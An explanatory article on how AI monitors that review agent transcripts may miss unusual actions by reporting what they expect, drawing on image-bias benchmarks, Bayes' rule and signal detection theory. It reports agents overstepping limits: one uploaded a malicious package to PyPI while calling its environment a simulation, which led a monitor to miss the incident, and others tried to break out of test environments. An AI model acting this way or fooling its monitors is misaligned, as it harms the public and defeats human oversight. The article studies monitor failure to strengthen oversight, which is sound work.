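# When AI monitors report what they expect rather than what is there

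## What an AI monitor does and how expectation can mislead it

An AI monitor is an AI model that reads the record of another AI agent's actions and flags what looks wrong. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and send messages, and it may work for hours without a person watching. Each run produces a trajectory (companies often say "transcript"), a step-by-step record of what the agent saw, wrote and did. Large developers collect far more trajectories than people can read, so they use other models to read them.

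Nearly all the records an AI monitor reads are ordinary, and companies run monitors to catch the rare one that isn't. AI models have a known tendency to answer from what is typical, often even when the input shows something else. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave leading models pictures of animals with an extra leg, such as a dog with five, and the models usually gave the normal count. A monitor with the same tendency could mistake a strange action for the routine one it resembles, and so miss the kind of record it is there to catch. It is less certain that monitors do this than the animal results might suggest.

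### How companies use monitors

AI developers increasingly use agents for internal work, including safety research and the training of new models. They worry that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could use its access to this work for sabotage. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how such agents are monitored. A monitor reads the agents' transcripts and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is a concern and decide what to do. The monitoring is "offline", meaning that it happens after the agent has acted.

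To test their monitors, OpenAI and Anthropic write synthetic attacks, transcripts that contain the sort of harm a misaligned agent might do, and check whether the monitors flag them. GovAI considers the published results too thin for an outsider to judge how well this works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag a synthetic attack, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript, and the company does not report how many reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the blatant cases. GovAI also asks for synthetic attacks that resemble real ones. This may be the most important request for catching errors caused by expectation, because a transcript full of obvious harm is a poor test of whether a monitor will mistake an odd action for a normal one.

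Some monitors act in real time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that watches test environments and, when a model tries to break out, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. According to the same post, human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags on flawed training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

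Models also check other models as judges, verifiers and auditors. A judge is a language model that grades another model's answer. A verifier decides whether an agent has completed its task. An auditor uses questions and tools to look for hidden or unintended behaviour in another model. All of them can make the same two errors. A miss is a harmful or unusual case that the checker lets pass, and a false alarm is an ordinary case that it flags.

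The base rate is how common the unusual case is among everything the monitor sees, and it can be tiny. In September 2026 Anthropic described a search for cases in which its Claude models had reached the real internet during tests and done harm there. A first automatic pass over roughly 481 million transcripts looked for traces of internet access and sent 9.2 million on to Claude for review. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as bad, or about one incident per 120 million transcripts. Anthropic deliberately searched broadly, so this figure does not measure how often agents misbehave when they have the chance, and it excludes any incidents the search missed.

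### Priors and Bayes' rule

A prior is what a model expects before it uses the input. Some of it comes from training (dogs have four legs, most commands in a log are routine) and some from the surrounding context. Having a prior is no defect. Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, requires one. In odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

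The prior odds are how likely misconduct is relative to normal work before anyone looks at the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under misconduct divided by its probability under normal work. The posterior odds are the odds a reasoner should hold after seeing the evidence.

Suppose one action in a thousand is misconduct, so the prior odds of misconduct are 1 to 999. The monitor then sees something 100 times more likely in misconduct than in normal work, such as an agent switching off a log just before it copies a file. The odds rise to 100 to 999, a probability of 100/1,099, or about 9%, so "probably normal" is still the correct verdict.

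It is a poor report, though, because the probability of misconduct has risen about ninetyfold and a reviewer who receives only the verdict sees the same word that the monitor gives every routine transcript. Suppose a second, independent sign appears an hour later, also 100 times more likely under misconduct. The odds are now 10,000 to 999, so a reviewer who has both pieces of evidence should put misconduct at about 91%, while one who has only two verdicts of "probably normal" sees no reason to worry. Even the 9% after the first sign might have justified a check, if the harm was serious and checking took little effort.

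Anthropic's search used weak evidence in a better way, to choose which transcripts to check further. Its first pass cut the number of transcripts by a factor of 52, to 9.2 million, and kept all four incidents. This multiplied the odds that any remaining transcript contained an incident by about 52, though any one of them still almost certainly did not.

All this assumes that the monitor reads the evidence correctly before weighing it. A monitor gives a prior-driven answer when it reports what is typical although the input shows something else. For example, it might report that the agent had tidied up its logs, as agents do every night, when the agent had in fact switched off the log. That misreading would reduce the likelihood ratio from 100 to about 1 before any weighing began, and no later weighing could correct it. The monitor could answer "normal" either because it had weighed the evidence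 properly or because it had never registered it. Asking it whether the agent switched off the log would distinguish the two cases.

A monitor can also pick up a false expectation from the transcript it reads. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, its model Claude Mythos 5 was working on a security exercise. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called the environment a simulation. Anthropic later tested new offline monitors, which use that reasoning, on the incidents. They caught the others but would have missed this one, because the agent's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each tool output without the earlier context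 were much more likely to take it as evidence of a real system. This is a single case, and being persuaded by another model's argument is not quite the same as following a habit from training. Still, the monitor concluded that nothing real was at stake despite clear evidence of a real system in the transcript.

### Why average accuracy hides the loss

In an invented example, a monitor checks 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90 of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 999 (1%) of the 99,900 ordinary ones, so its accuracy is 98.99%. If it caught only 45 harmful actions and raised the same number of false alarms, it would be catching half as many, but its accuracy would fall by less than 0.05 percentage points, to 98.95%. A monitor that never flagged anything would have a higher accuracy than either, at 99.9%.

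Precision, the share of flags that are true, has a different weakness because it depends on how common harmful actions are. For the good monitor in the illustration it is about 8% (90 flags out of 1,089). On a test set in which half the actions are harmful, the same monitor would score about 99%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmark builders set the share of harmful cases far above the rate in any deployment. A benchmark's F1 score, which combines precision with the catch rate, is therefore a poor guide to how the monitor will behave in use.

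The loss would be even harder to spot in daily operation, because reviewers mostly see what the monitor flags. In the illustration, the review queue shrinks from 1,089 items to 1,044, which could just as easily happen in a week with less activity.

A paired test can expose a monitor that answers from expectation. The tester asks the same question about a typical input and a version with one detail altered. Such a monitor gets the typical input right and the altered one wrong, and little besides expectation could explain the difference. Most of these tests so far give pictures to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The altered picture of a familiar thing is called a counterfactual image. Across 16 models, *CounterCount* (2026) found an accuracy of 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones, while people's accuracy stayed near the maximum. Knowing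 the subject was enough to answer correctly on the ordinary pictures, so the first figure alone would have wrongly suggested that the models looked and counted.

The wrong answers a model gives can also help distinguish expectation from poor counting. A model that simply counts badly should give a range of wrong numbers, whereas errors from expectation cluster on one number. Vo and colleagues use the term "bias rate" for the share of answers to altered inputs that give the typical, and therefore wrong, answer.

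A paired test cannot measure how often a monitor misses things in deployment, because half of the test's inputs are unusual by design, a larger share than in real logs.

### Telling cases apart and setting the threshold

Many monitors give each record a suspicion score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a record goes to a human. When catches fall, the scores may have stopped separating harmful records from ordinary ones. Or the scores may separate them perfectly well while the threshold sits too high. Psychologists who study human observers keep these apart with signal detection theory, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, set out its two measures. Sensitivity, or d′, is how well the observer can tell targets from everything else. Criterion, or c, is the observer's decision threshold for saying "present". In the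 standard version of the theory, where z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The good monitor in the illustration, with 90% hits and 1% false alarms, has a d′ of about 3.6. If hits fall to 45% and false alarms stay at 1%, d′ drops to about 2.2, which means the monitor has become worse at telling cases apart. If d′ instead stays at 3.6 and someone raises the threshold until hits fall to 45%, false alarms almost disappear and accuracy goes up.

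| Monitor in the illustration | Harmful actions caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 99,900 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working well | 90 | 999 | 98.99% |
| Worse at telling cases apart | 45 | 999 | 98.95% |
| Same ability, higher threshold | 45 | about 9 | 99.94% |
| Never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 99.90% |

If the threshold is too high, the operator can lower it, though reviewers will then have more records to check. Lowering it helps little when the monitor has read a harmful action as routine, because most of the additional records flagged will be ordinary ones. Expectation could cause either problem. The model might miss the odd detail and misread the action, or it might register the detail but give it too little weight to flag the record.

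Operators cannot always set the threshold where they like. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, the capacity for human review sets the tolerable false-alarm rate in practice. The paper cites a 2024 set-up by Greenblatt and colleagues in which people could review only 2% of trajectories. Scores also take a limited number of values. If a monitor gives its maximum score to 3% of harmless records and reviewers can handle only 2%, no threshold is usable.

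### The same problem in people

The idea that expectation shapes what an observer sees is much older than AI. Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist, held that perception is a kind of unconscious inference, in which the mind uses past experience to work out what most likely caused the incomplete signals it receives.

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, tested the effect of expectation by flashing playing cards at 28 students, at first for 10 milliseconds and then for longer, up to one second. Some were trick cards with the colour reversed, such as a red six of spades. Students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise a normal card and 114 for a trick card. All but one of the students at some point reported a trick card as a normal one, and one called a black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row.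 Experience with trick cards helped a good deal, though practice with normal cards did not. Students who saw a trick card first needed 360 milliseconds to recognise it, and those who had already seen two or three needed 84.

Bruner and Postman interpreted this as resistance to the unexpected, but that interpretation is open to dispute. FORRT's catalogue of replications, *On the Perception of Incongruity*, lists one re-examination, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. They called their findings "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities".

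Research on rare targets is closer to a monitor's situation. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of the same fourteen radiologists read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Evans and colleagues admit that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the base rate, but they would have expected radiologists to be more motivated when the patients seemed real, which should have led to fewer misses in the clinic.

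Evidence pooled by Caruso and colleagues from 62 comparisons in 29 publications suggests that people miss rare targets mostly because they are reluctant to report them, rather than because they fail to see them. When targets were rare, observers became far less willing to answer "present" (a standardised difference of −1.80, which is very large), while their ability to tell cases apart showed no reliable change. The most extreme shifts came from small studies, so publication bias may have inflated the figure. The effect was also stronger when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right, because they were then repeatedly told that "absent" was correct. Caruso and colleagues note that in some classification tasks without feedback the effect reverses, and people start to see the rare category in doubtful cases.

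A lower threshold would recover much of what AI monitors miss if they were like these observers, but they may not be. When a model gives the wrong number of legs for an animal in plain view, the error looks more like misreading than caution.

### Three links in the argument

The argument from altered photographs to a monitor that lets sabotage through has three steps, and each needs its own evidence.

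1. Models give prior-driven answers. Paired tests bear on this directly, above all when the errors pile up on the typical answer.
2. They do so on the inputs that monitors read. Those are mostly long text records of commands, code, tool output and another model's reasoning. A fault in the way models handle pictures might never show up there. Video sits somewhere in between, and there the relevant fault is normality bias, a tendency to describe an abnormal event as an ordinary one.
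3. This causes misses of unusual actions. Monitors have plenty of other reasons to miss things: the record is too long, the harm takes expertise to recognise, the agent hides it, the threshold is too high. A high miss rate alone therefore settles nothing. The telling experiment would keep the harmful action fixed, change only what the monitor has been led to expect, and count whether the misses go up.

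## Familiar images with one detail changed

Most of the evidence for the first link, that models sometimes answer from expectation, comes from pictures of familiar things with one detail changed. Anyone can check the right answer by looking at the picture, so there is little room to dispute it. The 2025 results were stark, but the 2026 results are more mixed and depend heavily on the kind of detail changed.

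### Animals with an extra leg

Vo and colleagues built their benchmark, VLMBias, around subjects that every large model can recognize. OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known animals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash made a side view of each and then added a leg. The researchers kept only the clear pictures, which left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They altered car and shoe logos in much the same way. They used code to draw flags, chess positions and game boards, adding or removing a single star, stripe, row or column, or removing or replacing one chess piece.

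Earlier tests often put the misleading idea into the question, as in "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" for a picture in which the cat is smaller. A model that gets this wrong may be following the wording, so the error is weak evidence of how it uses the picture. VLMBias uses neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

The researchers first tested five models (o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7) on 66 unaltered pictures, and all five answered every question correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the typical version of the picture. Accuracy was lowest on the animal-leg task, at 2.12%.

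If anything, the 17% average overstates how well the models did. One of the seven tasks used optical illusions, and half of those pictures were unaltered, so the well-known answer was right for them. The models scored about 51% on that task, roughly what guessing would give. The average over the other six tasks is about 11%.

Vo and colleagues also asked yes/no questions, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The right answer for every altered picture was no. The models answered correctly for all the original pictures but only 25.11% of the altered ones. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the models were not guessing. This suggests that asking a monitor about a suspicious detail may not be a reliable way to check it.

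In another experiment, the researchers wrote the subject's name on the altered picture, for example "Adidas" on a shoe with four stripes. Accuracy fell by another two to six points. This drop is small, probably because the models had already recognised the shoe, but it comes from changing only what the models expect while the stripes stay the same.

Vo and colleagues presented this work at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. The five models date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are out of date, but GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later that year, showed a similar bias. Some of the errors may have been due more to difficulty seeing the details than to expectation. Accuracy was 0.44% on car logos, which take up little of the picture, and 17.57% on the larger shoe logos. People working under a time limit scored from roughly 45% to 96%, so parts of the test were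 hard for them too.

### Expectation or poor counting

A model that gets an altered picture wrong may be reporting what it expects, or it may be bad at counting. *CounterCount* uses 554 pairs of pictures to separate these two explanations. The pairs cover 379 subjects, including rabbits with four ears and cottages with three chimneys. An image model made an ordinary picture and then changed the number of one part, keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. People checked every pair.

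Most of the counts are small, which matters because vision-language models count worse as the number of objects grows. If a model reports 13 stripes on a flag that has 14, it may have given the usual number or miscounted. It is unlikely to miscount two or three ears, so a wrong answer there is stronger evidence that the model reported what it expected.

The unaltered version of each picture provides a second check. A model that tends to miss a leg should also report that some normal dogs have three, but the models were right on more than 90% of the unaltered pictures and only about half of the altered ones.

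People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, so the changed parts were plainly visible. These scores use the majority vote of 25 screened participants per picture, so a single person would probably do a little worse.

Most of the wrong answers also match what the models would expect to see. On altered pictures, the models gave the typical count 39.1% of the time and another wrong number 11.4% of the time, so 77% of their errors were the typical count. The questions were multiple choice, and the typical count was one of three wrong options, so evenly spread errors would have landed on it a third of the time. When the models had to produce a number without options, the typical count still made up about 74% of errors.

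Poor counting plays some part. Accuracy on altered pictures falls from 69% when the right answer is two to 20% when it is seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures shows no such decline, since a model's training lets it answer that a spider has eight legs without counting them.

Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, so a buyer who tested only those would have picked it. On the altered pictures it scored only 47.5%, while two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 64.6% and 62.1%.

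In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) went further and replaced the pictures with random noise. The eight models they tested, all older ones, still averaged more than 95% on common-sense questions about the ordinary pictures that the noise had replaced.

### Missing parts and skipped steps

In *CounterCount*, models overlooked missing parts far more often than extra ones. The bias rate was 64–67% when the edit removed something, such as one of four legs, and 22–36% when it added something, such as two more tails.

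This could matter a good deal for monitors, because many of the things an agent can do wrong are omissions, such as not running the tests or not asking for an approval that its instructions require. A strange command appears in the record, but a monitor can catch a skipped step only by noticing that an expected line is missing. If models fill gaps in records as they fill gaps in pictures, a monitor will be more likely to miss an agent that skipped the tests than one that ran a strange command.

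That prediction comes from studies of pictures, and none of them tested it on agents' records. The comparison between additions and removals is also loose, because the edits changed different parts of different subjects (a giraffe gained heads, a gecko lost legs), which may explain some of the gap. Models can miss additions too. VLMBias only added legs to its animals, and the models of early 2025 missed nearly all of the extra legs.

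### Some subjects are much harder than others

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of altered picture in a benchmark called PriVE-Bench. GPT-5's results varied considerably among them.

| What changed in the picture | Ordinary pictures, correct | Altered pictures, correct | Altered pictures, typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expected part is missing | 97.1% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
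| The number of parts or objects | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| The logo or pattern on a fashion item | 67.8% | 44.3% | 54.5% |
| A usual feature of a common object, such as its colour (the "industry" set) | 72.6% | 85.1% | 14.5% |
| The tumour in a brain scan, swapped in from another type of scan | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% |

GPT-5 got 15.1% of the altered counts right and 85.1% of the altered industry pictures. A plausible reason is that a wrong colour is obvious at a glance, while a model has to go through the parts one by one to notice a wrong count. But GPT-5 did worse on the ordinary industry pictures than on the altered ones, so something else about those questions must have affected the scores, and the 85.1% does not measure resistance to expectation alone. The pattern also does not hold for every model, since Gemma-3-27B did slightly worse on the industry set (21.6%) than on counting (27.6%).

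GPT-5 did much better when an expected part was missing than when a count had changed, which complicates the *CounterCount* result. This may be partly because the model was asked whether the part was there, which directed it to the right place. If that carries over to monitors, they might do better with a list of required steps to look for than with a general request to report anything unusual.

PriVE-Bench is a stress test. Its prompts give the usual expectation explicitly before the question about the picture, and Sun and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning where they could. Its scores should therefore not be compared with those from neutral questions. The set-up is still plausible for a monitor, because its operator may well describe the agent's normal work in the prompt.

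*CounterCount* also found that accuracy on altered pictures differed widely by subject, at 20% for insects and other crawling creatures and 82% for houses. The models gave the typical count for 73% of the altered crawling creatures but only 9% of the houses. This may be because real spiders all have eight legs, whereas real houses vary in how many chimneys they have, so a model has less reason to expect a particular number. If so, monitors should be least reliable where an agent's work is most uniform. Flags do not fit this explanation well, because their designs are fixed but the models still got 78% of the altered ones right.

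### Odd actions

Monitors mostly judge what somebody did, so a test of odd actions is closer to their work than a test of odd counts. In *Seeing vs. Believing*, Ling, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present CAIT, a benchmark of 400 pictures they made in which two parties swap their usual roles, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger or a bear cub bottle-feeding a zookeeper. For each picture, the model chooses between a sentence with the usual roles and one with the roles shown.

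Five people averaged 94.8%, taking less than four seconds a question. Among the leading proprietary models, Grok-4.3 scored 89.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 86.3% and GPT-5.4 80.5%.

Smaller open models that answered immediately scored between 33% and 48%. These scores are below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, although Ling and colleagues describe them as chance level. A model that scores 33% chooses the usual sentence about two times in three, even though the picture shows the opposite. Small open models that reasoned before answering scored higher, at 55% to 68%.

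The best models score better here than on counting, but they get a lot of help because one of the two sentences describes the odd reading. A monitor that has not yet found anything suspicious gets no such description.

In a second experiment, the model under test described the picture without knowing the question, and another model then used only that description to choose the sentence with the right roles. The four proprietary models now scored 78% to 84%. When the answering models worked from the texts the pictures were based on instead, they got about 98% right, so most of the errors came from the descriptions. These scores are more relevant than the first experiment's to a monitor that summarises a record before anyone has raised a concern.

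Several weak models showed the opposite pattern, doing better when they described the image than when they chose a sentence. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters chose the right sentence 38% of the time, but the answering models chose correctly 76% of the time when they used its descriptions. It could often report the odd action when describing the scene, but chose the ordinary sentence when that was an option. A monitor that has to choose from a list that includes "routine activity" might make the same error.

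### Objections to the tests

Nearly all these pictures are synthetic, and image generators also tend to draw the familiar version. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often produced the usual four. If a picture shows only a half-formed fifth leg, "four" could be a reasonable answer. Human checking catches many of these faults, and the near-perfect human scores in *CounterCount* suggest that few faulty pictures got through. The flags and chess positions in VLMBias avoid the problem because code drew them exactly, and models still got only 9% of the flags and 26% of the chess positions right.

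The rarity of five-legged dogs hardly excuses a wrong answer about a clear picture that people read correctly in seconds. It would excuse a wrong answer about a blurred photograph, where, by Bayes' rule, an apparent fifth leg is more likely to be a tail or a trick of the light.

*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the problem by using scenes that are rare but do occur. Its benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, has 4,500 questions and uses generated pictures only where the researchers could not find real photographs. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer is 114. When asked what the boy wrote, most of the models said 114. Children often get sums wrong, so rarity doesn't excuse the mistake. The same mistake would be a problem in a monitor, which has to report what another party wrote even when it is wrong.

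The same researchers compared six models and found that agreement on the expected answer was below 80%, suggesting that models do not all share the same expectations. They also found that models could answer more than 15% of the questions in existing benchmarks correctly without a picture. On a benchmark with one fixed "typical" answer, a model that happens to expect the unusual answer will score as though it had looked carefully.

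ViSiP-Bench measures how often a model shown a picture repeats the answer it gave without it. Each model first answers the questions without the pictures. The researchers discard the questions it gets right, then ask the rest again with the pictures. GPT-5.5 repeated its first answer 26.0% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 28.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 30.4%. Their accuracy on the same questions was 69.9%, 68.0% and 65.9%, so close to nine in ten of their errors repeated their first answers.

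Models therefore still report what they expect when a test does not assume shared expectations. The objection that expectations may not be shared was always weak for the leg counts, because every model in VLMBias gave the usual number for the unaltered animals. It is stronger for matters such as customs, where what is typical is less settled.

*CounterCount* switched reasoning off for its main comparison, but a monitor in use may well reason before it answers. Switching reasoning on for four open-weight models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points. The paper gives no such result for GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5, so Sonnet 5's 47.5%, measured without reasoning, may understate what it can do.

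### How far newer models have improved

Each benchmark uses different pictures and questions, so comparing their headline scores by date does not show whether models have improved. Comparing models within one test is safer. Ma and colleagues found that InternVL3.5 with 38 billion parameters scored 63.0%, against 56.5% for the previous version of the same size. Among the Qwen models, accuracy rose from 34.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 51.3% for the 8-billion Qwen3-VL, then fell to 39.4% for the 9-billion Qwen3.5.

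The evidence on whether larger models do better is mixed. Vo and colleagues found that the larger models in two open families, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, were more biased than the smaller ones. In *CounterCount*, larger models generally did better, except in the Gemma-3 family. Ma and colleagues conclude that scale does not reliably help, yet in every open family they tested, the largest model repeated its blind answers less often than the smallest. In Qwen2.5-VL, which got worse with size in Vo and colleagues' tests, the rate fell from 63.2% for the smallest model to 37.0% for the largest. Size may help with some kinds of expectation but not others, or the results may depend on the choice of pictures.

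In an informal test, *Testing Gemini 3 Pro* (Batra, 2025), the model got four out of four drawings in the style of VLMBias right. This may not mean the problem is gone, because the drawings were crude. The cat was an orange oval on six straight lines, with the words "Count carefully!" underneath, and the chess position was five black circles on a board, for which there is no typical number. A sketch like this may not resemble a cat enough to make the model default to four legs.

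None of these studies tested Gemini 4, GPT-6 or any of the Claude Fable models, so the size of the bias in the strongest current systems is unknown. The closest evidence comes from models a few months older, whose results varied with the task. GPT-5.4 got most of the odd actions right and GPT-5.5 got most of the rare scenes right, while Sonnet 5, answering without reasoning, got fewer than half of the altered counts right.

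## The odd cell in a regular pattern, and attempts to make models look again

The altered animals, logos and flags test expectations that models learned in training. One part of VLMBias instead tests an expectation that a model forms from the picture itself, using an invented pattern that no model could have seen in training.

### A pattern with one exception

Vo and colleagues drew square grids with six to twelve cells on a side. Each cell held either circles, like the face of a die, or tally marks. Cells along the edge held one, and the number rose with each step towards the centre, to six at most. The researchers then changed a single cell that was not on the edge. They added or removed a tally mark, or they removed a circle or replaced it with another shape. The models had to count what was in that cell.

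The five models were right 22.44% of the time, and 56.02% of their wrong answers gave the number the pattern predicted. World knowledge cannot explain this, because nothing outside the picture suggests that a particular cell should hold three circles. A model could expect three only because of the surrounding cells.

The evidence is weaker for the grids than for the animals. Models gave the expected number in 43% of all answers about the grids, compared with 94% for the animals. Some of the errors may have nothing to do with expectation. Cells at the same distance from the edge hold the same number, so a model that read a neighbouring cell by mistake would often give the pattern's number. The researchers also left the grids out of their check on unaltered pictures, so there is no score on ordinary cells for comparison.

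Accuracy was 17% when something was missing from the cell and 28% when the researchers had added or replaced something. *CounterCount* similarly found that models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. GPT-5 got 85% of the altered chess positions right but 18% of the grids, no better than the older models.

The grid resembles a long routine record with one odd step. Suppose an agent copies a file to the company's backup server every hour, and one night copies it to an outside address instead. The entries around that step make it look like another backup, just as the surrounding cells make the odd cell look regular.

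The grid test resembles monitoring only in part. A monitor reads the address as text, which may be easier than finding a small cell in a picture and counting the marks in it. But the question told the models which cell to look at, while a monitor has to find the odd step among thousands. The grid test is evidence that an expectation can come from the input itself, but it does not measure how often monitors miss such a step.

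### Hiding the familiar context

Researchers have tried to correct these errors by changing the picture, the instructions or the way the model works. The table shows how much each change raised accuracy on altered pictures.

| Change | Study | Models | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the background | Vo and colleagues | 5 | 21.1 |
| Blur everything but the counted part | *CounterCount* | 16 | 4.3 |
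| Warn that images may be altered | *CounterCount* | 16 | 4.3 |
| Let the model reason before it answers | *CounterCount* | 4 | 3.8 |
| Ask the model to double-check | Vo and colleagues | 5 | 2.7 |
| Provide tools for zooming and cropping | Vo and colleagues | 1 | 1.9 |
| Tell the model to use only what is visible | Vo and colleagues | 5 | 1.9 |
| Ask the model to find each leg, then count (animals only) | Vo and colleagues | 5 | 0.7 |

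The two studies used different pictures and models, and accuracy started much lower in VLMBias, so small differences between their gains mean little. Removing the background still stands out, because it raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%. Vo and colleagues used a segmentation tool to cut the object out of each photograph, and used code to remove or substantially change the background of the drawn pictures.

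The share of typical answers fell by almost twice as much, from 75.70% to 35.12%. About half of the typical answers that disappeared became correct, and the rest became other wrong numbers. Removing the familiar setting weakened the expectation, but the models often still could not count what was left.

Blurring helped much less. *CounterCount* kept the counted part sharp and blurred everything else, including the rest of the animal or object. A blurred outline may still be recognisable, and a sharp leg or feather can be enough to identify a bird. The researchers also chose the blur strength by testing one 8-billion-parameter model, so it may not have been best for the other fifteen.

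The equivalent for a monitor might be to show it one action at a time, without the routine around it. Slight evidence that this could work comes from the Claude Mythos 5 incident, where copies of the model that saw each tool output without the earlier context were more likely to recognise a real system. But an action is often suspicious only because of its context. For example, deleting a temporary file is ordinary unless the agent has just copied customer data into it. The researchers also knew which part of the picture mattered before they hid the rest, whereas a monitor's operator usually doesn't know in advance which action matters.

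### Warnings and second looks

The simplest remedy is a warning. *CounterCount* told models that some images were digitally altered and that counts might be unrealistic, and added: "Count only what you actually see." Average accuracy on altered pictures rose from 49.5% to 53.8%, with little effect on ordinary ones. The same warning hardly changed people's scores, from 97.5% to 97.8%, because they were already counting from the picture.

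Instructions helped even less in VLMBias, where asking o4-mini to double-check its answer raised its accuracy by only 0.36 points. When Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 five times on every question, the models gave their most common answer 93% of the time. Their stated confidence averaged 91%, but they were right only 18% of the time. An operator who looked for low confidence or disagreement between runs would have missed most of these mistakes.

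Even giving the models a normal example for comparison did not help. The researchers put the original animal next to its altered version and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The correct answer was always no, but the five models gave it only 11.76% of the time, while guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Showing a monitor a normal record may therefore not help it spot an odd one. With text, at least, an ordinary program can compare two records line by line and show the monitor where they differ.

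The wording of a question can also lower accuracy. When Vo and colleagues named the subject, for example by writing "this Sudoku puzzle" instead of "this puzzle", accuracy fell by 2.4 points for Sonnet 3.7 and 7.1 points for o4-mini. More than half of o4-mini's loss came from the chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess) positions, where its accuracy fell from 44% to 16%. *CounterCount* found almost no difference between "parrot" and "animal", so the effect seems to depend on the subject and the model. This is still a reason to be cautious about opening a monitor's prompt with a description of the agent's usual work.

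### More reasoning and better tools

Reasoning before answering gave a small gain in *CounterCount*, even though the models could write up to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words). The gain was 4.6 points when the models had to produce a number rather than choose from options. These results come from a single run.

Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned longer, then declined. They call the decline overthinking, but the models set their own reasoning length and may have reasoned longest on the questions that were hardest for them. Typical answers kept getting rarer as reasoning got longer, so during the decline a growing share of the errors were other wrong numbers. On 36.1% of questions, o3 did not reason at all.

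Extra time made a much bigger difference to people. Vo and colleagues showed pictures of animals to 78 participants. Those who saw each picture for 0.2 seconds got 50% of the altered animals right, and those who had two seconds got 94%. People can use the extra time to look at the legs again, but a model can write a long chain of reasoning that starts from a wrong first impression and never returns to the picture.

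Vo and colleagues compared o4-mini without tools to o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could use code to zoom in on and crop the picture. Accuracy rose only from 23.18% to 25.08% with tools. The model used its tools on 29.66% of questions, and when it did, its accuracy averaged 51.59% across the tasks. The researchers concluded that the tools work well and that the model is too confident to use them.

The results for individual tasks cast doubt on that conclusion. o4-mini used tools most often on the grids (47% of questions) and the animals (40%), where tools helped least. When it used them, it got 19% of the grid questions and 8% of the animal questions right. The high average comes from tasks such as logos and optical illusions, where it seldom used tools and may have done so mainly on questions it could answer. Using tools more often might therefore not help much.

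Models trained to point at objects did far better on the animals. Moondream and two versions of Molmo, which can mark the position of each thing they count, averaged 36% on VLMBias, about twice the score of the five larger commercial models. When the 72-billion-parameter Molmo marked the legs, it counted them correctly on 90% of the altered animals. The Molmo models did not always point. They pointed more often when asked to "Count the legs" than when asked "How many legs", and their accuracy over all the tasks was also higher with the "Count" wording, at 45% against 29%.

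Having to mark each leg makes it harder to answer from the name of the animal. A similar requirement, such as quoting the exact line behind each conclusion, might help a monitor, though these results come only from pictures. Even with pointing, the three models averaged only 6% on the grids.

### Worked examples of altered pictures

Another approach, called in-context learning, is to put pictures with their correct answers in the prompt before the real question, without retraining the model. Vo and colleagues tried this on the animal pictures with two examples, one animal with four legs and one with five. They report that it does not help, but their figures support this for only one of the two models they tested, o4-mini, whose accuracy rose from 0.18% to 1.84%. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 25.27%.

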